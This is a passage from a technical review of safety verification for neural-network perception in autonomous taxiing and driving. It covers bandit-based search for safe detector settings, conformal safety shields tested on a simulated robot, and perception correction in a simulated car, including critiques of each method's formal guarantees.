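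Simulating 10,000 encounters for each of the 3,528 combinations would take about 35 million simulations. The study instead uses "smoothing bandits", named after the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. Each combination is a machine, and each simulation is one pull, which ends in success or failure. After every pull, the algorithm picks the next combination to test, favouring those that are probably safe or that it has seldom tried. It stops testing a combination once the results give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below the limit. Smoothing means that each result also informs the estimates for neighbouring combinations, since two detectors with almost the same range should be about equally safe.

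On the pendulum, where the limit was a 10% chance of failure, 500 simulated runs identified most of the safe combinations, compared with 4.41 million runs for the full grid. Much of this reduction comes from sharing results between neighbouring combinations. Without sharing, a combination needs at least 28 runs with no failures to reach 95% confidence, so 500 runs could clear no more than 17 of the 441 combinations. The results therefore depend heavily on the assumption that neighbours behave alike. If safety changes abruptly, results from neighbours could make an unsafe combination look safe. Katz and colleagues reduced this risk by having the algorithm learn from the data how widely to share results around each point. In their final comparison, this version was the most efficient on both the pendulum and the aircraft problem, and at least 95% of the combinations it labelled safe were safe.

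A requirement of this kind gives the designer a target, such as a minimum detection range, but not a way to reach it. Risk-driven training might be one way. Within its field of view, the simplified detector's detection rate depends only on distance. It would need more detail to represent the effect of risk-driven training, which deliberately improves detection more in some encounters than in others at the same distance.

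### Handling errors after training

Even a network that meets its requirement will sometimes be wrong. The slides for Katz's thesis defence (2023) list runtime monitoring as future work, and other groups have developed methods that intervene while the system is running, without changing the network.

In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) applied their method to taxiing, using a simulated TurtleBot4, a small wheeled robot, in place of the aircraft. They divided its position and heading into 15 states and gave it three actions: left, right and straight on. Their method uses conformal prediction, which checks a network against labelled examples and then has it output a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A "shield" permits an action only if, for every state in the set, the chance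 of failure over the next few steps can then stay below a limit λ.

Scarbro and colleagues computed the results from a probabilistic model of the robot and its measured perception errors. Failure was generally less likely with the shield than with one that used a single estimate. At 95% confidence, the robot was also more likely to complete its run. At 99% and above, the sets grew so large that often no action was acceptable for every state in them, and the robot got stuck. Getting stuck may be tolerable for an aircraft on a taxiway, which can usually stop and call for help, but it would be much worse for an aircraft trying to avoid a collision.

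The formal guarantee is weaker than its name suggests. The theorem limits the chance of failure over n steps to 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, but it assumes perfect perception and a robot that never gets stuck. Even under those assumptions, the strictest setting in the experiments, λ = 0.1, gives a limit of 96% over 30 steps, which is too high to offer much assurance. The paper leaves a proof for imperfect perception to future work. One obstacle is that the shield changes which states the robot visits, so the labelled examples no longer represent the images its camera records.

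The method in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, which acts on the riskiest possible state, always leaves the controller an action to take. The paper reports tests on a simulated car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, in 54 scenarios combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. All 54 ended safely when the controller received the true state. When it relied on the perception networks instead, only the nine clear-weather scenarios ended safely. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and those drives were 2.8% longer on average as a result.

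The safety proof requires perception errors to stay within set bounds. On new data they did so only 91.2% of the time, and the paper attributes the 12 remaining failures to the times they exceeded those bounds. If such lapses were independent, 99% of drives with 50 readings would include at least one, so the proof would seldom apply to a whole drive. The case for the method rests mainly on the 33 rescues.

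The method would also be harder to apply to taxiing than to braking. Its proof relies on ranking states by risk, which works for braking because braking for the nearest possible position of the car ahead is also safe if that car is further away. Steering states can't be ranked this way when the set extends to both sides of the centreline. If the aircraft might be 8 m to the right or 7 m to the left, the method would steer hard left, which is the wrong way if the aircraft is already on the left. The shield would look for an action acceptable on both sides, and if it found none, the aircraft would have no permitted action.
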